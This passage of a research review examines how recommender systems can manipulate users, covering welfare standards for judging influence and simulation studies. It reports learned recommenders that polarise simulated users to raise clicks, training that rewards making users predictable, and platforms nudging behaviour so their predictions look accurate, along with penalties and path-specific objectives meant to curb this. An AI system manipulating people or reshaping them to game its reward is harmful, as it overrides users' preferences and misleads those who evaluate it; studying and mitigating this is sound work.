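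This avoids the circularity when influence works by misleading people. If viewers under autoplay think they have watched for 20 minutes when they have watched for an hour, a researcher can discover the mistake by asking them. But some viewers know exactly what autoplay does and how late it is, and keep watching anyway. To exclude their choices, a researcher would need evidence of a hidden malfunction, as with addiction.

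### People who choose the same way in every frame

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion requires knowing what the same person would choose in different frames, but a company often observes each person in only one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, address this problem by comparing groups.

Suppose a company randomly assigns users to two screens. On the screen that favours X, 70% choose X. On the screen that favours Y, 40% choose X. Assume that no one would choose Y on the screen favouring X but X on the screen favouring Y. Then the 40% who choose X on the screen favouring Y would choose it on either screen, and the 30% who choose Y on the screen favouring X would choose Y on either screen. The remaining 30% choose whichever option their screen favours.

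Goldin and Reck also assume that the frame doesn't change which option people prefer, and that people who choose consistently choose what they prefer. The share of consistent choosers who prefer X is then 0.40/(0.40 + 0.30), or about 57%. The choices of people who follow the frame don't reveal their preferences, so between 40% and 70% of all users prefer X.

If users who follow the frame have the same mix of preferences as everyone else, the screen favouring X leads about 13% of all users to choose the wrong option, and the screen favouring Y leads about 17% to do so. Unlike Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, this method can estimate the harm from each frame without excluding either frame.

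However, people who follow the frame may well have different preferences from those who don't. Some may follow it because they have little at stake, and people who prefer X may have less at stake than people who prefer Y. In data on enrolment in an employer's pension plan, Goldin and Reck found a strong relationship between preferring to enrol and being sensitive to the default. They propose adjusting for characteristics such as education, or running experiments that make people easier to sway without changing what they want, for example by having them memorise a ten-digit number first.

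The estimates are also much weaker if the frame pushes some people away from the option it favours. The same figures of 70% and 40% would then show only that at least 57% of consistent choosers prefer X, and that between 10% and 100% of all users do.

The method also can't detect a bias that acts in every frame, which is a more serious problem for detecting manipulation. Goldin and Reck give the example of people who overvalue immediate rewards and therefore take a smaller, earlier payment whichever option is the default. The method counts this choice as their preference. Likewise, it would count people who can't stop watching, whether autoplay is on or off, as preferring to continue. If an app became compelling enough to keep everyone watching under both settings, the method would find no harm.

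### Comparing a complex description with a simple one

One frame is easier to defend as the standard when it states what the other leaves people to work out. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2022), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, use this idea to test whether financial education improves decisions. They ask people to value the same payment twice, under a complex description and a simple one. The complex description might be the proceeds of $10 invested for 36 days at 2% a day, compounded daily. The simple one is $20 in 36 days, about the same amount. Someone who understands compound interest should value the two equally, however impatient they are.

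The gap between the two valuations measures "deliberative competence": the smaller the gap, the greater the competence. Suppose someone would pay $15 today for the simple offer but only $9 for the complex one. If the investment costs $10, they turn down the complex offer even though it is worth $15 to them, and so lose $5. The loss approaches $6 as the price falls towards $9. At prices below $9 or above $15, they make the same decision under both descriptions and lose nothing. The $6 gap is therefore the most the misunderstanding can cost them.

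The 2021 working paper describes two online experiments, with 504 and 401 participants, in which each person valued ten payments under both descriptions. Some first watched a lesson on compound interest taken from a popular investment guide, while a control group watched one on another investment topic. The second experiment added practice questions and individual feedback to both lessons.

By the usual measures, the two lessons on compound interest were about equally effective:

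| | Without practice: control | Without practice: taught | With practice: control | With practice: taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions answered correctly | 39% | 68% | 37% | 69% |
| Value today of each future dollar, complex description | 59 cents | 73 cents | 60 cents | 75 cents |

The average gap between the two valuations, which was about 25% of the future payment in the control groups, shrank only when the lesson included practice and feedback. The lesson without practice raised valuations generally, including those of people who already overestimated compound interest. Because most people underestimate it, the higher valuations look like an improvement even though the average gap did not shrink.

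The working paper also tested that lesson's rhetoric and substance separately. The rhetoric-only version, which included a remark attributed to Einstein about the power of compound interest, raised valuations nearly as much as the full lesson but barely improved test scores. The substance-only version did the opposite. Influence can therefore push people in the direction experts recommend without helping them choose better on average.

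The method doesn't require the simple choice to be perfect. Someone who is too impatient will undervalue the payment under both descriptions. Under certain assumptions, though, this changes the measured gap by the same factor for every lesson, so the lessons can still be compared.

Correcting one mistake can make people worse off if that mistake was offsetting another. For example, people who overestimate the calories in food may eat more once they learn the true figures. Ambuehl and colleagues deliberately judge each correction as if someone else will fix the remaining problems, so by their standard telling people the true figures is an improvement.

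Researchers could run a similar test for autoplay by asking viewers how much they value another hour of video, with and without telling them how much sleep they would lose. This would measure how far viewers misjudge the lost sleep, but it would miss the problem of viewers who know how much they will lose and still can't stop.

### Whether there is an inner rational agent

*Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) questions whether there are true preferences to recover. It argues that behavioural welfare economics treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices, and that psychology provides no reason to believe in such an agent. For example, someone in a cafeteria may take whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the display. Perfect information, attention and self-control might not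 change this, because how much the person wants the cake may depend on how it is displayed, in which case neither choice is an error.

The objection is strongest against attempts to estimate the hidden preferences of people whose choices follow the frame. Goldin and Reck say that anyone who thinks these people have no relevant preferences can use only the results for consistent choosers. The objection applies less directly to Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, which Bernheim says defines welfare in terms of choice itself rather than underlying objectives. The objection is weakest for compound interest, where the two descriptions lead to the same payment and people can get the arithmetic wrong.

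In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), Sugden proposes judging people's opportunities instead of their preferences. By this criterion, having more options is better, even if a person chooses incoherently among them. The analyst therefore doesn't have to decide what anyone really wants, and the criterion gives a clear answer in Dai and Koh's main example. Targeted advertising that raises the price is harmful whether the analyst uses initial or final valuations, because everyone loses the opportunity to buy at the old price. Advertising that leads the monopolist to cut the price is an improvement, even for the people it persuades to buy.

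The opportunity criterion is permissive about influence that leaves people's options unchanged, which includes much of what people call manipulation. It also needs a rule for options that are hard to find. A cancel button hidden behind six menus is still formally available, but many customers will never reach it.

The standards give different answers about autoplay:

| Standard | What counts as harmful influence | Is autoplay harmful? |
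|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel, counting every frame | Removing an option that the person always chooses over what is left | No verdict |
| Bernheim and Rangel, excluding suspect frames | Using a misunderstanding to get someone to choose an option they reject in every other frame | Yes, if viewers misjudge what they are choosing and otherwise stop |
| Goldin and Reck | Moving people who follow the frame to the option they don't prefer | Yes, for those who would prefer to stop |
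| Ambuehl and colleagues | Widening the gap between how people value an option and how they would value it if they understood it | Yes, if it makes viewers misjudge the cost of continuing |
| Sugden | Taking away options or making them more expensive | No, if stopping is as easy as before |

### Why behaviour can't separate preferences from irrationality

A platform can't learn what each user wants from behavioural data without further assumptions, so collecting more data doesn't remove the need to choose a standard. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this limit in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Even if the observer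 knows what the person would do in every possible situation, any reward function fits that behaviour when combined with a suitable planner.

The most extreme example reverses both the planner and the reward function. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p(−R) is the same behaviour as p(R). In the logit rule, this means changing the sign of β and the sign of the difference in value between the options. The late-night viewer with β = 2, for whom stopping is worth 1 more than continuing, stops with probability 0.88. A viewer with β = −2, for whom stopping is worth 1 less, also stops with probability 0.88. The second viewer wants to continue but usually picks the worse option, so a countdown that keeps this viewer watching would be a benefit.

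Choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't rule out the reversed description, because it is almost exactly as simple as the original. Other absurd descriptions are probably simpler than the truth. One is that people are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do in every situation, which would mean that autoplay always gives viewers what they want. Another is that people want nothing and act by reflex. A sensible description has to include much more, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd descriptions are close to the simplest possible, given a reasonable programming language for measuring simplicity, but they argue only informally that sensible descriptions are more complex.

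The result doesn't imply that we know nothing about what people want. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which don't come from observation alone. Requiring β to be positive is one, and so is Goldin and Reck's assumption that consistent choosers choose what they prefer. Some of these assumptions are hard to doubt, but more behavioural data can't replace them.

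One response is to make the assumptions explicit. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues that allows only specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and infers the biases and the preferences together. Another approach starts with a planner that makes only random errors and adjusts it to fit systematic ones. Both could still go wrong if people's real biases differ too much from what the method assumes.

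Another response is to use data about how people reach their decisions. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that *his* hand is better. An observer could tell these opposite preferences apart by seeing how she estimated her chances, provided they knew what each step in her reasoning represented. That is much harder to establish for a brain than for a computer program with labelled variables.

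Even with the right reward function, a definition of manipulation needs a baseline. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system overrides a person's preferences when it puts them in a situation where they behave badly by the standard of those preferences. They measure this against the best result the system could have brought about, so failing to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding. The countdown leaves the late-night viewer 0.73 below that best result, since the viewer stops only 27% of the time. But an app with no countdown also leaves the viewer 0.12 below it, because it doesn't correct the viewer's ordinary mistakes.

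## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users

A definition can establish that changing a person would raise a system's reward, but not that a learning algorithm would discover how to do it. Researchers have used simulated users to test whether algorithms do discover this. Simulation also avoids the problem that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, because the researchers specify the users' preferences. The drawback is that they also have to specify how those preferences change.

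### Users who become easier to predict

A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm causes. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a good collision alarm makes collisions rarer.

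Their simulated news service has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each step works as follows:

1. A user arrives, more often from a type that is loyal to the service.
2. The recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on an article according to their type's interests.
3. That type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article.
4. That type becomes slightly more interested in the top article's topic, relative to other topics.

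The third rule represents people drifting away from a service that doesn't suit them. The fourth is based on the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a claim more believable.

The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the next click, and its training doesn't reward it for making later clicks easier to predict. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive to change users is *present* because changing them would improve accuracy. It is *hidden* if the network wouldn't learn to change users more often than chance, even with unlimited training, and *revealed* if it would. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

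The researchers then changed the training method but kept the same measure of performance. In population-based training, 20 networks learn in parallel, each with its own copy of the users. After every ten steps, the method replaces the least accurate fifth of the networks with copies of the most accurate fifth. A network is more likely to avoid replacement if its earlier recommendations left it with predictable users, so selection can favour networks that make their users more predictable, even though each network's own training ignores this effect.

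Over 20 trials, population-based training made the networks accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Among networks with the same accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60% and less when accuracy was below that. The results depended on starting with a roughly even mix of users and on loyalty changing faster than interests.

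Krueger and colleagues stress that users change in this environment "by construction", so the finding is only that the training method can increase the change. Some of the change also isn't manipulation, since accuracy rises if hard-to-predict users leave, even though no individual's preferences have changed.

A simpler test isolates the effect of the training method. A learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current round's reward but subtracts 1 from the next round's, so constant defection averages −0.5 per round and constant cooperation averages 0. A learner that maximizes only the current round's reward should defect. Ordinary training produced defection, but population-based training often produced cooperation when the population was large and selection was frequent. Even Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning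 method, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs with a discount factor of zero, although this required a particular starting point. Designers therefore can't be sure that a system is short-sighted just because they set it to ignore future rewards.

### Making predictions come true

A company could also deliberately change its users to make its predictions look good. Research on "performative prediction" concerns predictions that alter the outcomes they forecast. According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), that research addresses how a learner can choose a good predictor despite this feedback. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) instead analyses how a platform could profit from the feedback.

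In their example, a ride-sharing platform wants to sell an insurer predictions of how much drivers will use its app while driving, a sign of risk. It gives the insurer predictions for a sample of drivers, then over the next week sends each driver more or fewer notifications to push their behaviour towards the prediction. The insurer then checks the predictions against what the drivers did and finds them impressively accurate.

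Without interference, the expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

Error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the unpredictable variation between similar drivers, bias is the average gap between actual and predicted behaviour, and variance is the instability that comes from training the model on limited data. If the platform changes behaviour by an average of C, the error becomes:

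Error = new noise + (C + bias)² + variance

Suppose that drivers use the app for 20% of their driving time, but the model predicts 30%, so the bias is −10 percentage points. If the noise is 25 and the variance is 1, the error is (−10)² + 25 + 1 = 126. Notifications that raise usage by 10 points cut the error to 26 without improving the model. If they also make drivers behave more alike, reducing the noise to 4, the error falls to 5. Raising usage by more than 20 points would increase the error, unless the noise fell enough to compensate.

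The harm is unusually clear here because drivers whom the model labels dangerous become more dangerous. The insurer also loses, since the predictions will be less accurate for drivers whom the platform hasn't influenced. Shmueli and Tafti argue that platforms have the means and motive to use this strategy, but offer no evidence that any platform has done so.

### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) examines recommenders whose reward is engagement. Its causal influence diagram includes a hidden variable for the interests and opinions that the system's records don't capture. For example, two students might click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the photos. Their records are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on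 an article about federal politics next.

Recommendations can change this hidden variable, which in turn affects later clicks, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans build two definitions on this:

- User tampering is *learnable* if the system can affect the user's hidden interests and would increase its expected reward by doing so.
- A system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences.

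Tampering can be learnable without being exploited, since a system may never learn to act on an incentive to tamper. The second definition may be too broad, because it could include a recommender that only follows its users' tastes. If such a recommender never plans ahead but adapts to tastes that its own recommendations have changed, it could still learn a different policy from one trained on users with fixed tastes.

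Earlier work on "reward tampering" describes agents that alter their own reward function so that the same outcome earns a higher score. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that user tampering is different because the user is part of the environment, even though the user's clicks determine the reward. The reward function stays fixed, with a click always worth 1, and the user's interests determine how likely a click is. Changing those interests therefore changes the transition probabilities of the Markov decision process, so Kasirzadeh and Evans describe user tampering as "transition tampering".

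The distinction matters because several remedies for reward tampering assume that the states the agent observes contain no information about the hidden parameters. A recommender's states consist largely of past clicks, which are useful because they reveal the user's interests.

### The recommender that polarised its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether an algorithm would exploit user tampering by simulating a recommender that makes 30 recommendations per episode, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The recommender receives a reward of 1 for each click and observes only how many posts it has shown from each source and how many the user has clicked.

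The simulation has five users. The "strong left" user clicks on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on other posts with probability 0.1. The "moderate left" user clicks on left-wing posts with probability 0.3, centrist posts with probability 0.25 and right-wing posts with probability 0.1. Two users on the right mirror these. The centrist clicks on centrist posts with probability 0.4 and on other posts with probability 0.2.

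Seeing a post from the opposing side makes a left-wing or right-wing user more likely to click on posts from their own side. Each such post multiplies that probability by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum of 0.75. The rule doesn't apply to the centrist.

A simplified calculation shows why a recommender can benefit from polarising users. Suppose the factor is always 1.1 and the recommender shows the strong left user some right-wing posts, then left-wing posts for the rest of the episode.

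| Right-wing posts shown first | Chance of clicking each left-wing post afterwards | Expected clicks from 30 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 14.7 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 18.0 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 16.0 |

Each right-wing post loses about 0.3 clicks at first, but showing seven of them raises total clicks by half. With these numbers, the tactic wouldn't increase total clicks in an episode of eight or fewer recommendations.

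Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender by basic Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state by trial and error. They chose the basic version because it provably converges to the best policy, whereas the deep-learning version that commercial research favours might settle on a harmless policy even when a tampering policy would earn more reward. They then ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each user.

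With left-wing users, the recommender spent most of the first quarter of the episode showing centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the type of user. In the second quarter, it mainly showed right-wing posts, although the users rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it mainly showed left-wing posts, which the users were now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but showed the centrist content that matched their initial preferences. The same three phases appeared with four new users who weren't included in training, and repeated retraining led to the same strategy.

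A crude baseline policy that recommended at random for the first third of the episode, then stuck with whichever source had the best click rate, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that the algorithm converged on tampering even though safer policies did about as well. But the baseline also influences users, because its random phase shows opposing posts to left-wing and right-wing users. Some of its reward may therefore come from accidentally polarising them.

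The simulation is good evidence that user tampering is learnable. Nobody programmed the algorithm to polarise users, and it found a strategy that required giving up clicks early in the episode. It isn't evidence that recommenders do this to real people, because the researchers wrote the polarisation rule into the environment. They based the rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, but call their version greatly simplified. The simulation was also tiny compared with a commercial feed.

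The recommender's strategy also depends on the rule for how users' interests change. If people became more interested in whatever they saw, as in Krueger and colleagues' environment, the best way to polarise a left-wing user would be to show left-wing posts from the start. The recommender would never have to give up clicks, and its behaviour would look like ordinary personalisation. The tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation is easy to spot partly because, under their rule, the recommender loses clicks at first.

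### Exploiting comparisons within a list

A recommender can also exploit how people choose without changing their lasting preferences. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, tested whether algorithms get more clicks by understanding users better or by exploiting their bounded rationality. They first showed each simulated user every item on its own, recorded the chance of a click, and counted the items with the highest chances as that user's favourites.

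Their Manipulation Score compares an algorithm's list with the same items ranked by the user's initial preferences. A score of 1 means no manipulation. The score rises if the algorithm's list gets more clicks or if favourites make up a smaller share of them. For example, suppose users click on 20% of items in the reference ranking, and 60% of those clicks go to favourites. If they click on 30% of items in the algorithm's list, and 40% of those clicks go to favourites, the score is e^0.4, or about 1.49.

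Algorithms that modelled how items in a list affect one another tended to get more clicks than algorithms that scored each item separately, but a smaller share of those clicks went to favourites. In one case, the algorithm exploited comparison bias by placing an item after similar but worse ones, which acted much like decoys. Algorithms also became more manipulative when they learned from a more manipulative recommender's data. A company that trains each new system on the last one's logs could therefore pass on manipulation unintentionally.

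Zhu and colleagues deliberately ignore intent. They count as manipulation any change in preferences that increases the platform's revenue, which would include a new interest that the user is glad to have discovered. Their welfare standard also treats seeing an item alone as the neutral frame, although comparing it with alternatives can sometimes help people judge it.

### Newer models of the user

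Simulations from 2025 and 2026 use more varied models of how users respond. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who choose partly by habit and partly by planning ahead. Its baseline, an engagement-maximising recommender, only tracks which content users have recently accepted. Users for whom most content was addictive mostly ended up choosing short-term rewards too often, a pattern the researchers classify as addicted. Users for whom most content wasn't addictive gradually left the platform. A recommender can therefore draw simulated users into harmful habits without planning to change them.

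In other models, users can resist the recommender's influence. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), Mollabagher and Naghizadeh study users who know that content influences them and respond by consuming less of it. They prove that these users can prevent or limit unwanted changes to their opinions while still getting some benefit from the platform. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the idea to social networks. Both papers assume that users notice the influence, and covert manipulation would make it harder to notice.

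Control theorists have looked for conditions under which the feedback between recommender and users becomes unstable. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) proves that weighting engagement too heavily relative to penalties, such as a penalty for polarisation, can make opinions grow more extreme without limit or leave no optimal policy. Real opinions can't become infinitely extreme, so the result is more useful for identifying badly designed objectives than for predicting what would happen to people.

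Researchers can also use language models as simulated users instead of writing the users' behavior by hand. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users browsed a catalogue that recommended only action and horror films. They tended to rate those genres higher, especially after more than 20 pages. This resembles the effect of repeated exposure on people, but a language model may produce it for other reasons, such as a record full of action and horror films.

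*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) simulates networks of 100 language-model users. Four recommendation methods increased polarisation by 0.05 to 0.12 on the study's measure, compared with a baseline in which users interacted only with their neighbours. But the recommenders also showed users more content, and the differences shrank when the researchers matched the number of posts users saw. This means part of the apparent effect came from the amount of content rather than how the algorithm selected it.

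## Penalties and training objectives that discourage influence, tested in simulation

Researchers have also used small simulations of users to test three ways to keep an algorithm from learning to change its users for a higher reward. Designers can subtract a penalty for the change, calculate the reward as if the change had not happened, or stop the algorithm from looking far enough ahead to benefit from the change.

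### Predicting how a new recommender would change people

Carroll and colleagues (2022) want companies to estimate an induced preference shift before they deploy the recommender that would cause it. Krueger and colleagues and Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rules for how their users change by hand. This method learns the rules from records of what users saw and what they picked:

1. A neural network reads a user's past feeds and choices and estimates the user's current preferences.
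2. An assumed choice rule turns those preferences into a probability of picking each item in the next feed.
3. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match what users really picked.
4. To try out a new recommender, the researchers let it choose a feed, draw a simulated choice from the network's prediction, add both to the user's history and repeat.

Averaging many such runs gives the preferences that users would probably have at any later time. An earlier recommender may have changed the preferences of users in the records, so additional networks estimate their original preferences from their later choices and rerun their history under a different recommender. These reruns were somewhat less accurate than the other estimates.

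The second step uses a logit choice rule. The method needs some assumption of this kind because choices alone don't reveal preferences. When the researchers gave the network a moderately wrong rationality parameter, its estimates stayed close to those of an ideal observer who knew exactly how the users worked. Larger errors worsened both its estimates and its predictions of users' choices. The poor predictions would give a company some warning, except when two explanations, such as compulsion and enjoyment, predict the same choices.

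### Safe shifts and the penalty

Predicting how people will change isn't enough to judge whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues (2022) list a few "safe shifts" that they trust not to be very harmful, instead of defining bad changes. A recommender that takes users far from all of these shifts deserves investigation, though it may turn out to be harmless.

In the first safe shift, users keep their initial preferences. The second is the natural preference shift, which is ideally how preferences would develop if people could see and process all the available content and had full control over how their preferences changed. Nobody can observe such people, so the paper substitutes users of a recommender that picks items at random.

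The distance from a safe shift depends on the items that users picked under the real recommender:

Distance = total value of the items under the user's current preferences − total value of the same items under the safe preferences

In the paper's simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preferences. Suppose a user's preferences start at 130° and would have drifted to 80° under random recommendations, but the recommender has moved them to 270°, and the user picks an item at 270°. The item is worth 1 under the user's current preferences, −0.77 under their initial preferences and −0.98 under their natural preferences, the ones at 80°. It therefore adds 1.77 to the distance from initial preferences and 1.98 to the distance from natural preferences.

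The penalised objective is engagement minus a weighted sum of the two distances. If both weights are one third, this simplifies to the average of the item's values under the user's initial, natural and current preferences. The item at 270° then scores −0.25, even though the user now likes it as much as possible. If the recommender had let the user drift to 105° and the user had picked an item there, the score would have been 0.94.

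### Users who are easier to please in one place

The researchers designed the simulation to reward a recommender for changing its users. The rationality parameter varies around the circle, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°, so users at 270° more reliably choose what they like. Under the paper's choice formula, an even mix of content gives a user at 80° an average value of about 0.45 per item, and a user at 270° about 0.86. A recommender can therefore increase engagement by moving people to 270°, even without getting better at finding items for them.

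The recommender can shift users' preferences because users adapt to what they expect to see. Each user expects future feeds to resemble the most common items in the current one, and tends to adopt preferences that those feeds would satisfy, though existing preferences still carry weight. When one kind of content fills the feed, users therefore have a reason to start liking it.

All users began near 130°. Under random recommendations, they drifted mainly towards 80°. A recommender that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-run engagement drove them to the other peak. A myopic recommender, which considers only the next choice, pushed them the same way but less strongly. The table gives the average total value of the items users picked, for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

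| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic, no penalty | Long-run, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | Long-run, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, long-run training produced the most engagement, but the items had negative value by the users' initial or natural standards. With the penalty, the items had positive value by those standards, but engagement fell by about 30%. The paper describes this drop as slight, though a company might disagree.

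The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 mainly shows that training worked, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise the same three terms with the same equal weights. It would show that users were better off only if the three terms together measured their welfare, and the paper presents them as a hedge between imperfect measures.

Under the penalised long-run recommender, the items were worth more by users' initial preferences (6.21) than by their current ones (5.28), which suggests that the penalty also held back ordinary changes in their preferences.

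A real company couldn't train on the true dynamics of its users, so the researchers repeated the test with recommenders trained on the learned user model. They scored these recommenders using the true dynamics, and the sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The learned model would therefore have been good enough to train a recommender that avoided the large shifts.

The model was less accurate for the unpenalised recommender, and made it look better than it was. It estimated a sum of 7.17 instead of 3.36, and a score under natural preferences of 1.48 instead of −1.83. A company relying on these estimates would have wrongly concluded that the recommender benefited users by their natural preferences. Still, the model correctly ranked both penalised long-run recommenders above both unpenalised ones.

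The training records also made the task easier than it might be in practice. Half of them came from a recommender that showed an even mix of content 80% of the time, much like the random recommender that defines natural shifts. A company with few records of random feeds would have to extrapolate further.

### A random feed still influences people

A random recommender removes the algorithm's choices, but the feed users see still reflects the catalogue. If nine in ten videos on a platform are celebrity gossip, about nine in ten random recommendations will be too, and a user who adapts to them will count as having changed naturally.

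In some models of people, a random feed is harmful. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, left-wing and right-wing users become more partisan whenever they see a post from the other side. In the simplified calculation for the strong left user, seven such posts were enough to polarise the user fully, and a random feed of 30 posts would contain about ten. The natural preference shift in that simulation is therefore towards full polarisation, and a penalty for departing from that shift would discourage a recommender from leaving the user as they were. The term for initial preferences would have the opposite effect, so the outcome would depend on how the terms were weighted.

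### Leaving delicate state out of the reward

Anyone designing a penalty must decide how heavily to penalize each change in a person. Farquhar and colleagues (2022) try to avoid that decision. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is both subtle, meaning hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action can easily harm it. Political beliefs are an example, since it may be wrong for a company to rank them. A market price can also be delicate, because a trading program that moved it on purpose might be breaking the law.

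Their *path-specific objective* rewards an action only for effects that don't pass through the delicate state. To calculate it, the designer picks a default action and works out what the delicate state would have been if the agent had taken it. Each candidate action then gets the reward it would earn if the delicate state had that value and everything else responded as usual.

The recommender can gain clicks by agitating its user with political posts. If the neutral post is the default, the objective is calculated as if the user stayed calm throughout, so the neutral post scores highest, as it did with rewards based on a model of a calm user.

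The paper uses the graphical test for instrumental control incentives to prove that an agent trained this way has no such incentive on the delicate state. Imputing the default value deletes every arrow through which the agent's actions could reach that state, so no path from those actions to the reward runs through it.

The path-specific objective removes the recommender's incentive to change the user, but it also removes any incentive to avoid changing them. Suppose the political post would get 8 clicks from a calm user, but showing it agitates the user and reduces the clicks to 3. An ordinary recommender would show the neutral post, which gets 4. The path-specific objective still scores the political post at 8, so the recommender shows it and agitates the user.

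Farquhar and colleagues (2022) therefore require the delicate state to be *stable*, so that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling. One counterexample can show that a system is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove that one is stable. They also describe how people's beliefs could be unstable. If the content that someone finds most interesting also radicalises them, a recommender that optimises only for their interest will still radicalise them.

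### Pushing someone into a river, and recommending articles

The paper illustrates the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. A path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and fixed, so it always calculates as if the short path were blocked and takes the long one.

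If the agent sometimes acts at random, it may push the person into the river by accident. It then takes the short path, because the person is already in the river whatever it does next. The researchers consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. Similarly, a recommender won't plan to make someone obsessive, but will make full use of an obsession it has caused by accident.

The second experiment uses Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, in which population-based training had led recommenders to change their users more. Farquhar and colleagues (2022) treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the service as fair game. When deciding which networks to copy, they scored each one with imputed interests, which they produced in three ways:

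- by simulating how interests would have developed under random recommendations;
- by assuming that each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at each step;
- by holding interests at their starting values.

All three reduced the change in interests over 100 repetitions, the first slightly more than the others. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary scoring, loyalty changed as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

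But users' interests still changed under the path-specific objective, which removed only the part of the change that came from the incentive. Users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see, so even a completely random recommender changed their interests, and an accurate one changed them faster because it kept showing people the same topics. The users weren't stable by the paper's own definition, so removing the incentive didn't make the system safe.

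### Why an experiment can't measure the objective

A company generally cannot estimate the path-specific objective beyond a single step by testing it on real users, because the objective mixes two histories. Suppose today's post changes what a user reads next, and that reading affects later clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. The objective combines the direct effect of what the user reads after the actual post with the opinions they would have formed from what they would have read after the default post. No user experiences both histories, and comparing groups of users cannot reveal the combined effect without further assumptions.

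In a simulation, the designer can run both histories and combine them. The method therefore relies on a good model of the user, as the penalty does. It also needs a causal graph that separates delicate variables from the rest. Farquhar and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that it is unclear how to draw such a graph for real settings, and that psychological states such as beliefs are hard to observe.

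### What to compare the user with

Both methods compare the user with someone who had a different history, and a poor comparison can create new incentives. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed this for simulated robots penalized for disturbing their surroundings.

In one of their environments, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. A robot penalized for any irreversible departure from the starting state took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it. Similarly, a recommender penalized for departures from a user's initial preferences could try to prevent changes it didn't cause. If the user is becoming interested in politics through conversations with friends, the recommender can raise its score by distracting the user.

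One fix is to compare the world with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but this can lead the robot to undo its own work. In another environment, the robot earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Since the vase would have broken without the robot, an intact vase counted as a disturbance, so the robot put it back on the belt after collecting the reward. By the same logic, a tutoring program that had earned its reward for teaching a student fractions could reduce its penalty by helping the student forget them.

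Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only, given what has already happened. They also project both cases forward to catch delayed effects. The default in the path-specific objective similarly restarts from the present, so the ice-cream agent treats the person already being in the river as given.

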